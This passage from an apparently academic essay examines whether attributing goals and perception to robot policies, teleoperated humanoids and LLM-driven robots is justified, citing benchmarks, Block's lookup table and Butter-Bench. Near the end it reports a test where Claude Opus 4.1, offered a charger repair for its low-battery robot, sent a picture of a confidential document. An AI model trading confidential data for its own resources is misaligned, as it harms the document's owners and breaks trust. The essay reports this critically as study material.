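The first term is how likely the action is in that scene, regardless of the instruction. The second is how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose the training data make reaching for the soup 99 times as likely as reaching for the butter in one scene. If the word "butter" multiplies the odds of reaching for the butter by 20, the odds are still 99 to 20 for the soup, so the arm reaches for the soup 83 per cent of the time. A model like this does respond to the instruction, but someone watching which object it picked up would rarely be able to tell.

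That may reconcile the stress tests with *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which reports that language does influence these models' movements. According to the paper, LIBERO's short instructions and restricted scenes probably make the models look less sensitive to language than they would elsewhere.

There are other reasons to be cautious about some of the scores. *Flex-π* (2026) reports a fault in the LIBERO-Plus software, which added details such as the camera angle to instructions that should have stayed the same. *RageVLA* (2026) notes that LIBERO-PRO has two different tests with moved objects, only one of which counts for the leaderboard. Neither problem explains why an arm picks up soup when told to pick up butter.

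### What the models of 2026 do

Newer models have improved unevenly. The next table gives success rates, averaged over the four groups of tasks, on the two LIBERO-PRO changes that the 2025 models failed to handle.

| Model | Objects' positions swapped | Different task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 20.8 | 0.75 |
| PatchWAM (2026) | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| VPP2 (2026) | 42.3 | 47.8 |
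| Reasoning model (2026) | 57.5 | 57.4 |

*An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports the figures for PatchWAM, which succeeds in 98.4 per cent of unchanged tasks and 96.8 per cent of tasks with reworded instructions. A model can therefore score near 100 per cent and still fail almost completely when the task changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports the results for VPP2, and the last row comes from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

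The reasoning model scores much lower than π0.5 when the instruction is only reworded (73.3 per cent against 95.8) and when the objects look different (60.2 against 96.0). But its scores stay between 57 and 74 per cent across all four changes, while those of π0.5 range from under 1 to 96. For deciding whether an arm acts on what it sees and is told, consistent scores are better evidence than high ones, because an arm that relies on the usual layout fails whenever the layout changes, while a clumsy arm that goes for the right object fails at random.

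On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that succeeds 96.2 per cent of the time when the arm starts in a different pose. Every model in the 2025 study scored about 50 per cent or less under that change. The new model still does worse with changes in camera angle and large rearrangements of the objects. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) makes the tests harder by adding disturbances during a run. On one group of its tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scores from 0 to 93.3 per cent, depending on what changed.

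### Lifting a full carton

Even behaviour that changes in the expected direction can be an artefact. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, tested whether robot arms adjust for an object's weight, as people do by lifting heavier things later and more slowly. In simulation, Xu filled containers without changing their shape, increasing a milk carton's weight from about 32 to 309 grams, and signalled the change either in the instruction ("full carton of milk") or by showing the contents in an open container.

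Xu compared the first ten movement commands after the gripper closed, using the ratio

*R* = average difference between the two conditions / average difference between repeated runs of the same condition.

*R* was usually about 1, which means that the extra weight made no more difference than running the task again. One model, SmolVLA, lifted more slowly when the instruction said that the carton was full, with an *R* of 1.38 for vertical movement. But it slowed down just as much for "empty carton of milk", and nearly as much for "carton of milk", when the weight had not changed. It was responding to the new wording, although an observer of the slower lift would naturally say that it knew the carton was heavy. Two other models lifted faster when the contents were visible.

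Probes could still identify the heavier of two objects about 69 per cent of the time from the models' activity for the words that named the objects, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. As with the collision signal in the blind navigator, a successful probe does not show that the policy uses the information.

### Did the description ever refer to a goal or a percept?

A critic would be nearly right to say that "It wants the coin" never referred to anything in the CoinRun agent, and that training merely made the sentence predict well. The critic could say the same of "It sees the bottle", but the criticism does not hold for all such systems, because the maze network contains states that track the cheese and steer the agent. The maze network also does well on Bennett's unity condition, since it turns in every direction to reach the same corner. The CoinRun agent does less well because it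 mostly moves right.

Defenders of the intentional stance can reply that it always required success across a wide range of circumstances. An arm that closes on empty air fails this test, so the observer who credited it with seeing the bottle misapplied the stance.

This is right about the definition, but it makes the stance harder to use. One hundred thousand different levels look like a wide range of circumstances, but they didn't help because the coin's position, the one thing that mattered, never changed. To know whether a range is wide enough, an observer has to know what stayed fixed in training, which means knowing something about how the system was made. The intentional stance was attractive partly because it seemed not to require such knowledge.

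A single reach into the wrong place is weak evidence against a goal, because people also act out of habit. Whether the person or robot then corrects the mistake is much more informative. Someone who has moved the forks to a new drawer may reach into the old one for a week, but they notice that it is empty, look in another and find a fork, which is good evidence that they wanted one all along. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object well away from its usual place, the robot arms consistently failed to grasp it.

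Illusions are a similar case. Two equal lines can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, but we don't conclude that people can't see lines, because they judge most lengths correctly and can measure the lines and act on the result. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, showed vision-language models pictures that resembled famous illusions but weren't, such as circles that looked different in size and really were. Many of the models treated these as illusions. A model that has learned to answer "They're really the same size" would pass a test made up of standard illusions without comparing any circles.

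An observer who wants to attribute a goal or a perception to a trained system should therefore try at least these changes:

- Move the target away from whatever accompanied it in training, as with the coin and the wall.
- Remove the target or replace it. If the movement stays the same, the target was not guiding it.
- Keep the scene and change the command, then compare the result with a rewording and with nonsense. A system that follows instructions should do something different for a new command and the same thing for a rewording, and nonsense should not produce the usual task.
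- Change the camera angle or the lighting but leave the target where it is. This tests for something like Burge's perceptual constancies.
- Block the usual route or start the robot in an unusual pose, so that it has to reach the target by other means.

The results should be compared with a baseline that ignores the target, because an agent that ignored the coins would still have collected more than half of them.

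The changes should also be ones the system did not meet in training. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its overall score rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. Its score rose from 55.6 to 92.8 with a moved camera, which the new demonstrations included, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 with a different starting pose, which they did not include.

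## Humanoid robots: human observers and hidden operators

People watching a robot arm can infer its goal only from its movements. A humanoid robot gives them more cues, because its head turns and its arms reach much as a person's do, and people readily describe it in the terms they use for each other. Psychologists have often measured this readiness but have rarely checked whether such descriptions help anyone predict what a robot will do. Human operators remotely controlled some of the humanoids that have impressed the public since 2024. Observers can predict such a robot's behaviour well by attributing perception and goals to it, even when these belong to the operator.

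### Thirty-four stories about iCub

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) used photographs of iCub, a humanoid about the size of a small child. Each of the 34 items was a short story in three pictures, in which iCub grasped something, pointed, looked at something or moved its head. Two explanations appeared below the pictures, one giving a mechanical cause, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other a mental cause, such as curiosity or a desire. Participants moved a slider from the middle of a scale towards the explanation they found more plausible. The researchers scored its position from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

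The 106 participants were Italian speakers with an average age of 33, and 89 of them were completely unfamiliar with robots. The average score was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanical side, and averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above. This group's individual answers tended to fall near the ends of the scale, so they usually had a clear preference.

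Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards a humanoid. The range of scores is better evidence for this modest claim than their main statistical test, which showed that the average score was reliably above 0. The slider couldn't go below 0, so even a small minority of mental answers would have produced that result.

They also reported no difference between stories that showed iCub alone and stories that included people. But they based this on whether answers to similar stories were correlated, not on how high the scores were. Averaging the scores they list gives 54 for the 11 stories with one person, 29 for the two stories with two people, and 35 for the other 21. The stories differed in many other ways, so this is only a hint that a human partner makes a mental explanation more attractive.

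The questionnaire measures which of two ready-made sentences people prefer. The stories were fictional, and the researchers had digitally edited some of the pictures, so neither sentence gave the real cause of iCub's behavior and no answer was correct. The wording of the sentences also affects the score. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences on a scale from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), and the sentences meant to be mechanistic averaged 4.3. The researchers then rewrote 15 pairs. They tried to make a comparison version about a human, but people found mechanistic explanations of a person's actions very strange.

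In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed the questionnaire further and found in two studies that it had a reliable structure. Studies using other methods differ on how readily people attribute mental states to robots. In an earlier experiment that Marchesi and colleagues describe, people explained a humanoid's actions in much the same mental terms as a person's, but they were less confident about the robot. Thellman and Ziemke cite an experiment in which people could say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" it, and they preferred "identified", which leaves out the mental state. In *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed this research and found that researchers vary considerably in how they describe and study the phenomenon.

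Some of the variation may come from people switching between stances. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) use Dennett's distinction to explain why people regard a social robot as a mere artefact yet interact with it as if it were a real agent. On this view, a person can greet a robot receptionist and then look for its off switch without changing her mind about what it is.

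### Changing the words and keeping the machine

The way someone presents a machine can change how people describe it, even when the machine stays the same. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment on this with language models. The researchers made three videos, each based on one of Dennett's stances. One explained the mechanisms that generate text, one described the tasks the models are suitable for, and one presented the models as potential companions with intentions. The companion video affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models.

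Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, built software for studying how people attribute mental states to a robot. They chose a simulated wheeled robot so that a human-like body would not influence people's answers. The robot drives around a bookshop or a small house while a language model describes its behaviour in terms of beliefs and intentions, goals and functions, or low-level operations such as motor commands. An experimenter could show people the same recording with different descriptions and compare their answers. The paper includes sample conversations but no study with participants, so it doesn't show whether the style of explanation changes the stance people take.

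The samples show that the style of an explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy. When a user sends the robot to the bed, the mental commentary describes the bed as a "cozy spot where I can rest and recharge", although the robot is going there because of the user's command. The same commentary gives 95 per cent confidence in the robot's position, which could be literally true, since the program attaches a confidence value to each stored belief. The mechanical commentary sounds the most exact, but when the robot is heading to a bookshelf, it contains a velocity command whose numbers are actually the shelf's coordinates.

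### Why readiness to attribute is weak evidence

People will describe almost anything in mental terms if it behaves in a suggestive way. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the example of a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It ranked the key words it found and based its reply on the highest-ranked one. "My father is afraid of everybody" got a stock reply about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately.

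Her reaction and the iCub scores are evidence about people, and neither shows whether the descriptions predict what a robot will do. Someone who says that iCub is curious about a ball has not said what it will do next, and can fit the description to whatever happens. Two people could also put the slider at opposite ends and expect the same movement. Thellman and Ziemke quote Dennett's remark that it makes no difference to the calculation whether an observer attributes beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" to a computer. A questionnaire that asks people to choose between vocabularies may therefore measure a difference that has no effect on their predictions.

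Thellman and Ziemke set two requirements for a study of whether the stance is useful. Researchers have to record people's predictions, and they need good grounds for thinking those predictions come from particular mental states people attributed to the robot. The false-belief test, which Thellman and Ziemke proposed borrowing from child psychology, meets both requirements.

*Theory of Robot Mind* describes a version of the false-belief test for children, in which a small robot puts its ball in a box and leaves, and the child moves the ball into a bag. The child then has to say where the robot will look for the ball first. Two other questions, about where the ball is now and where it was before the robot left, check that the child has followed the story.

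### What can the robot see?

In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) gave tests of this kind to 155 people in four experiments. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two containers in front of it. Someone put a ball in the left container, drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the right container. The robot then pointed to a container when asked where the ball was. An eye-tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at just before it moved, which showed where they expected it to point.

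When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who gave a usable glance looked towards the arm on the side where the ball used to be. They apparently assumed that the robot, like a person, couldn't see through the curtain. When the curtain was transparent, four of ten looked that way and six looked towards the ball's new place. This split is consistent with chance, which suggests that people were unsure whether the robot could see through a curtain that they could see through. With so few glances, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency in either direction.

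A second experiment used an opaque curtain and containers that made distinctive noises. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people expected the robot to work out from the sounds that the ball had moved. But they also report that all eight usable glances went to the left arm, which, by their description of the design, would mean that people expected the robot not to hear the move. These statements contradict each other, so the result can't support much unless one of them is a slip.

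In the third experiment, the robot behaved as if its eyesight were unlike a person's, pointing to the right place despite the opaque curtain or to the wrong place despite the transparent one. The share of correct predictions rose from 26 per cent on the first trial to 64 per cent on the second, and stayed between 69 and 75 per cent on the last three. Thellman and Ziemke take this as a sign that people can gradually "tune in" to what a robot perceives.

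The same result could arise more simply if people learned that this robot always points to the ball, or always points to the place the ball has just left, without thinking about what the robot sees. An experimenter could test this by turning the robot to face the wall while the ball moves. People who thought the robot could see through curtains would expect it to fail, while people who had only learned that it was always right would expect it to succeed.

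In the last experiment, some participants read beforehand what the robot could and couldn't perceive. Their predictions were correct 63 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was for the opaque curtain alone. The overall result is weak evidence that telling people doesn't help, because there were only 74 predictions.

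Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that judging what a robot knows about its surroundings is a significant and difficult problem. Their experiments support this, but they don't show how useful the intentional stance is with a working robot. The Pepper robot in the videos had no vision, so which predictions counted as correct depended on what the researchers had decided it would do. A fuller test would use a robot like the delivery robot whose map still marks a chair that someone has removed. The researchers could read from the map what the robot had registered, and compare onlookers' predictions with what it did.

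### The person behind Optimus

Researchers sometimes use robots that a person partly controls. Pisaneschi and colleagues mention a study that measured what participants attributed to a robot while a remote operator partly controlled it. Who moves the robot doesn't matter in a study of what people think of it, but it matters a great deal to anyone drawing conclusions about the robot itself.

On 10 October 2024, Tesla showed guests its Optimus humanoids at "We, Robot", an event at a film studio near Los Angeles. The robots served drinks, played rock-paper-scissors and chatted. Bloomberg reported that they could walk without outside control, but that employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it.

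A year later, in October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid priced at $20,000. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it, an employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled it during every chore she saw. The robot took about a minute to fetch a bottle of water and about five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher. 1X planned to offer buyers a similar service, in which an employee would look through the robot's cameras and guide it in chores it had not learned.

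In such a system, the operator watches the robot's camera feed and moves their own hands. Software converts those movements into positions for the robot's joints and keeps the robot upright. An observer's descriptions of the robot can therefore be true of either the software or the operator. "It noticed that it was tipping over" may describe a state in the balance software, while "It understood my joke" describes the operator.

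The intentional stance works very well here. A guest who holds out an empty cup can predict that the robot will offer a drink, and one who makes a rude remark can predict an awkward reply. These predictions are probably more reliable than any guests could have made about an autonomous humanoid in 2024. They succeed because a person with beliefs and desires is choosing what the robot does. The operator's beliefs and desires might still differ from those the guests attribute to the robot. For example, an operator may hand over a drink to keep a shift running smoothly, while the guest thinks the robot is trying to be friendly.

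Distance alone doesn't settle whether the states guiding a robot belong to it. Shakey's world model was on a computer elsewhere in the building, but it still seems natural to call it Shakey's because the computer ran programs written to guide the robot, and the model described the robot's own rooms and tasks. The Tesla employees who operated humanoid robots remotely had beliefs, memories and plans long before they put on a headset and kept them after taking it off, so those states seem to belong to the employees rather than the robots.

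An observer could see this difference in the robots' behaviour. Suppose a guest tells a robot her name, and the operators then change shifts without sharing any information. The robot will no longer know her name. If the first operator moves to another robot, that robot will greet her by name although she has never met it. An observer who attributes beliefs to the robots' bodies will get both cases wrong, and can avoid these mistakes by attributing the beliefs to the operators instead.

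A robot's failures can also suggest that it has a hidden operator. In a video from a Tesla demonstration in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot raised both hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell over backwards. The robot wore no headset, so many viewers concluded that a remote operator had finished work and taken theirs off. This is plausible but not certain, because developers also train robots on recordings of human operators, and a network trained on such recordings could learn the gesture.

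### Peacocke's puppet and Block's table

Philosophers had imagined more extreme cases decades earlier, as objections to the idea that the right behaviour is enough for having beliefs. Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes one that Christopher Peacocke published in 1983. A human body has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer holds a vast but finite list of conditional statements, each specifying what a typical human would do given a particular history and present stimulation. The body therefore behaves exactly as a person would in any situation. Peacocke concluded that it has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

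The puppet resembles Optimus only in being controlled from elsewhere, because it depends on a list, whereas a thinking person operates Optimus. Byrne argues that the distance is misleading and inessential to the example. Shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the puppet's skull should not change our opinion of the puppet's mental life. Whatever is wrong with the puppet must then lie in how the computer produces its behaviour.

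In 1981, Block defended a view he calls psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

He argues against a refined version of the Turing test. In the original test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine, and the result depends on how gullible the judge is, as Weizenbaum's program shows. Under the refined version, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody happens to make.

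Block points out that the usual arguments against behaviourism do not refute the refined test. A good enough actor can pretend to be in pain, so no amount of wincing guarantees pain. But it is hard to see how something could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, since pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. To refute the test, he therefore needed a machine that passes it without thinking.

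The machine works like this:

1. Its makers collect every possible typed conversation of up to an hour, and keep those in which one side's contributions are sensible throughout.
2. They store all of these in the machine.
3. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and sends the reply that comes next in it.
4. After each new remark, it looks for a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and again sends the next reply.

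The machine always responds sensibly because its makers have prepared for everything the judge could type, but it only matches strings of letters. If the judge mentions that her brother is ill and asks ten minutes later who in her family is unwell, the machine answers correctly by finding a stored conversation in which that answer comes next, without drawing any inference.

A robot with a hidden operator is an awkward case for an interpretationist such as Dennett, because treating the robot as a rational partner predicts its replies about as well as it would predict a person's. A realist can say that the robot does not have the beliefs that the observer attributes to it.

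### Replies to the two objections

One reply is that the observer was right to take the intentional stance, but was applying it to a larger system than they realized. This is clearly right for Optimus, where the mind involved is the operator's. But it means that successful prediction doesn't show where the mind is, so it doesn't show that the robot itself perceives or has goals.

Attributing the belief to a larger system works less well for the table. That system would have to include the people who judged which conversations were sensible. They understood the sentence about the ill brother when they filed it, but they have no beliefs about today's judge and may have died long before she sat down. Their intelligence explains why the replies are good, but none of them believes that the judge's brother is ill, so the observer has no one to attribute that belief to.

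Another common reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose a conversation lasts 30 turns and the judge has only 1,000 possible remarks at each one. The makers would need to prepare for 1,000^30, or 10^90, sequences of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A robot's table would grow even faster, because a single black and white picture of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Anything that behaves sensibly across such a range must compress the problem somehow, for example by storing the brother's illness once and using it whenever relevant.

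This is a good reason to trust wide-ranging behaviour as evidence of inner states. But treating behaviour as evidence is the realist's position. Anyone who gives this reply concedes that a lookup table would lack something if it could exist, and that behaviour is convincing because it rules tables out. The reply also does not help where the range of behaviour is narrow. The simulated navigator that memorised its way around one house looked competent there using something close to a table of positions and moves.

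Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Block and Peacocke thought absurd, that the table machine and the marionette both count as thinkers. *Aliens, dreams and strange machines*, a Cambridge thesis, holds that a subject has a thought if the subject's actual situation provides enough evidence for it, or if a suitable alternative situation would. The thesis accepts that both cases then qualify, and denies that this refutes the theory. This keeps interpretationism intact, but it requires accepting that matching strings of letters can amount to thinking about somebody's brother.

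*Behaviorism and psychologism* tries to avoid that consequence by arguing that the fault in Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The argument has some merit, because the makers finished the table in advance. If the judge asks what has just fallen off her desk, the machine can't base its reply on what fell. But neither could a hidden person who couldn't see the desk. Peacocke's puppet also wouldn't show this weakness, because it receives current stimulation from its surroundings.

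An interpretationist can instead add a condition on inner causes. Byrne describes the theory in terms of an ideal interpreter, an observer whose best judgement about someone's beliefs is guaranteed to be true. The interpretationist can allow this observer to know certain inner facts. If people would withdraw a belief they had attributed on learning that the body is a hollow shell, the ideal interpreter can also know that the body is hollow.

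The condition has to describe the mechanism without mentioning minds. Byrne shows that it can't be that no thinking being is in control, because the interpreter would first have to know whether the Martians think. They might be puppets of Venusians, who might be puppets of Plutonians, and so on without end.

It also mustn't require a mechanism like the human one. Block imagines Martians who trade with people, write for their journals and make films they enjoy, but whose psychology works on different engineering principles from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent, and says psychologism doesn't require us to deny it.

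A more promising condition is that the system stores a piece of information once and uses it in many situations, as the Sokoban network uses its plan for a box to choose a series of moves. Block's table fails this condition because it has a separate entry for each conversation in which the brother's illness matters. The Martians could meet it, whatever they are made of. This is the largest concession among the replies, because it gives up the claim, which Byrne attributes to both Dennett and Davidson, that an interpreter never needs to look inside the system. The concession may be smaller for Dennett, who had already granted that finding a much too simple mechanism counts against an elaborate intentional account.

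## A language model in a vacuum robot: what its reports show

People controlled Tesla's Optimus. In 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems on practical jobs, had language models control a much simpler robot. As they work, these models explain their moves and send messages to the people around them, and one wrote pages about its own breakdown. An observer therefore has to interpret the robot's reports as well as its movements, and decide which of them are evidence of anything inside the system.

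### Passing the butter

The robot, a TurtleBot 4, has a wheeled base like that of a robot vacuum, with a laser scanner, a camera and a tray. Its standard software maps its surroundings while tracking its position in them (SLAM), plans paths, avoids obstacles and steers the robot onto its charging dock. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) connected language models to this software through a short list of commands, such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on the map, waiting, docking and sending a message. The model received photographs and a picture of the map, wrote some reasoning and chose a command, then received the result and chose again.

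Each model attempted six tasks, five times each:

- Search: find some packages near the exit.
- Infer: say which package probably contains butter. One is a paper bag with a label about keeping the contents cold.
- Absence: bring butter to a user who has left the place marked for him on the map, and notice that he isn't there.
- Wait: deliver the butter and stay until the user has taken it.
- Plan: reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres.
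- Whole job: collect the butter, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes.

For comparison, three people who knew neither the tasks nor the layout used a web page to steer the robot with the same commands. The table shows the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
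| Search | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Infer | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Absence | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 67 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 95 | 40 | 27 | 37 | 30 | 23 | 7 |

The two best models succeeded in 12 and 11 of their 30 runs, so their ranking means little. People also found waiting hard, scoring 50 per cent on it according to Sharrock and colleagues.

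No model noticed the missing user in any of its runs. The system photographed the surroundings at the end of every movement. An observer using Dennett's working rule would therefore have assumed that a model that had reached the desk knew nobody was there, and would have expected it to send a message asking where the user had gone.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent for planning, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot drifted round the corner and ended up within four metres of its goal. An observer who saw only the arrival would have been misled in the other direction, and would have said that the robot had worked out a way round.

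These scores come from 2025 models, and newer models control robots better. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, while a separate trained controller handled the walking. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 54 out of 100. The models still failed at tasks that required a stable memory of the layout or a reliable sense of their own position.

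GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can also specify a robot arm's movements directly. Williams (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it pauses for seconds before each movement. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes real-world trials in which it succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts at picking up and placing rigid objects, but only 9 of 23 attempts at driving around to find something. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real arms in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* and found that they could perform a variety of tasks, but not precisely or efficiently enough to finish within a practical number of actions.

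### Which part updates the map, and which part wants to dock

The description "It saw the chair, updated its map and planned a detour" could be true of the TurtleBot, but the language model would have done little of this. The SLAM software updates the map, and the path planner finds the way round the chair. If someone replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Llama 4 Maverick, the robot would map the corridor in the same way but drive to different places. Replacing one component at a time is a simple way to find out which part an attribution is true of.

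*Spatial and Semantic Reasoning for LLM-Driven Robot Navigation via MCP* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2026) provides an unusually clear example. In a simulated warehouse, the user typed "Update the map while moving." A standard mapping program updated the map, and the language model only chose where the robot would drive next. The model received the occupancy grid as an image, with free cells in white, unmapped cells in grey, and occupied cells darker the more likely they were to contain something. The robot mapped 97.8 per cent of the free space when Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose where to drive, and 99.8 per cent when GPT-5.5 did.

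The user then asked the robot to go to the smallest room. Claude succeeded in 26 of 30 trials and GPT-5.5 in 28. Some failures happened because the model mistook a corridor for a room. The language model thought the corridor was a room, but the mapping program didn't, because it had only recorded the walls and had no category for rooms. So one robot can contain both an accurate map and a mistaken reading of it, and an observer who attributes a single set of beliefs to the whole machine can't describe what went wrong.

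The division is different when the language model controls more of what the robot does. GPT-6 Astra was using a two-armed robot to put a flower into a vase, but the mouth of the vase wasn't in view of the camera on the arm holding the flower. The model moved the other arm until that arm's camera showed it, then inserted the flower. "It wanted a better look" describes the language model here, because no other component chose the camera's position.

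The statement that the TurtleBot "wants to dock" covers at least three things: the task a person types, the docking command the language model issues, and the built-in routine that steers the robot towards the dock. Power and behaviour were more directly connected in Grey Walter's tortoise Elsie, where a weak battery changed how its circuit responded to light. The TurtleBot's battery level reaches the language model only as a number in a status message. If an experimenter changed that number from 12 per cent to 90, nothing would prompt the model to send the robot to the dock, and the battery would presumably run out.

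In a related test, Sharrock and colleagues let the battery run low, led the model to believe that the charger was broken, and offered to repair it in return for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. The researchers suspected that the model hadn't understood that the document was confidential, so it may not have been knowingly trading a secret for power. Only a comparison with a fully charged robot could show whether the low battery made any difference.

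### The robot that could not dock

The idea for that test came from an accident during early development, outside the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot while the battery was running down and the dock had stopped working. The model repeatedly received the same instruction to dock.

The model's first replies were sensible. It reported that the docking command had timed out and that the battery was at 19 per cent and not charging, and it recommended checking whether the dock had power and whether anything was in the way. About twenty attempts later, it was writing mock crash reports. In one emergency notice, it wrote that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos" and that its last words were "I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave", which the computer HAL 9000 says in *2001: A Space Odyssey* when refusing to let an astronaut back into his ship. Later replies included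 notes from a therapy session on "docking anxiety", as well as a musical about failing to dock and reviews of it.

Tangermann, in the headline of *Researchers “Embodied” an LLM Into a Robot Vacuum*, reported that the model had "suffered an existential crisis" while thinking about its role in the world. The phrase came from the model's own text, but Tangermann reported it as something that had happened to the model.

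Sharrock and colleagues were concerned at first but couldn't reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

### What the text predicted

Whether a report is true is a separate question from whether it helps predict what a system will do next. The crisis text was a poor predictor of the robot's movement. HAL's line is a refusal, but a few replies later the model's musical put the number of docking attempts at twenty-five. A system that had "chosen chaos" might have driven off in some new direction. The published trace doesn't show this, though it consists of the model's text and doesn't list the robot's commands.

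The replies were a much better guide to later replies. By the 23rd, a reader could have predicted that the 24th would be another parody with the same battery figures. A language model continues the text in its context, which by then included a long run of increasingly theatrical replies. This would explain the escalation even if the model wasn't growing more distressed, although it doesn't rule distress out.

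An experimenter could test whether the model's replies were caused by the robot's low battery and broken dock or by the long transcript of failures. In one condition, the robot would still have a low battery and a broken dock, but the experimenter would delete the model's earlier replies before each attempt. In the other, the model would have a long transcript of failures, but about a printer that won't connect. If the replies stayed calm in the first condition and the model wrote a musical in the second, the transcript would be the cause.

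Even the sober parts of the text need checking. The replies kept giving the battery as 19 per cent, 14.11 volts and −0.91 amps, where the minus sign means that it was draining. At that rate, about 12.8 watts, the TurtleBot's battery of about 26 watt-hours should lose one per cent roughly every 73 seconds. Unless the model made about twenty-five failed docking attempts in little more than a minute, either the status message had frozen or the model was copying old numbers. The musical even includes a line saying that every reading stays the same. Battery reports are easy to check because the voltage exists independently of what the model writes.

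### Why the words are weak evidence

People are used to treating fluent language as a sign of a mind, since until recently only people produced it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the resulting error "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Coherence, emotional wording and talk about oneself create the impression that someone is there, even when the text is too little evidence of it. Freire and colleagues add that this doesn't make every attribution wrong.

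The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober turned the worry into an argument modeled on mimicry in nature in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024). A monarch butterfly's wing pattern warns birds that the butterfly is poisonous. The viceroy butterfly has similar wings because resembling a monarch kept its ancestors from being eaten. A bird-watcher who knows this can't conclude from the pattern that a viceroy is poisonous, because the resemblance has another explanation.

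Schwitzgebel and Pober then apply this to machines. In people, saying "I'm anxious" is fairly good evidence of anxiety. Language models produce the same sentence because developers trained them to write like people. So the resemblance alone is no reason to conclude that the model is anxious. Schwitzgebel and Pober conclude only that anyone who thinks such systems have experience needs some other argument, not that the systems lack it.

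Butter-Bench reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when told to pass the butter, once replied "What is my purpose?" and then "Oh my god". These lines, which sound like despair, come from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which a robot learns that it exists to pass butter. Claude's crisis also drew on familiar robot stories, and HAL's line is the most obvious of its borrowings.

If Claude Sonnet 3.5 would write "docking anxiety" after twenty failures whether or not it had any such state, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the words should not change an observer's estimate of whether it had that state.

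In *What Has Feelings?* (2023), Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a related difficulty that they call the gaming problem. Scientists who want to know whether crabs feel pain look for behavioural signs, such as tending a wound or giving up a good shell to escape an electric shock. These signs are useful because crabs don't learn them from human writing. A language model's training data, however, describe the signs, the experiments and the conclusions people drew from them, so a model trained to satisfy people can produce the signs without having the feelings they normally indicate. More behavioural tests of the same kind don't help much, because descriptions of those tests end up in the training data too.

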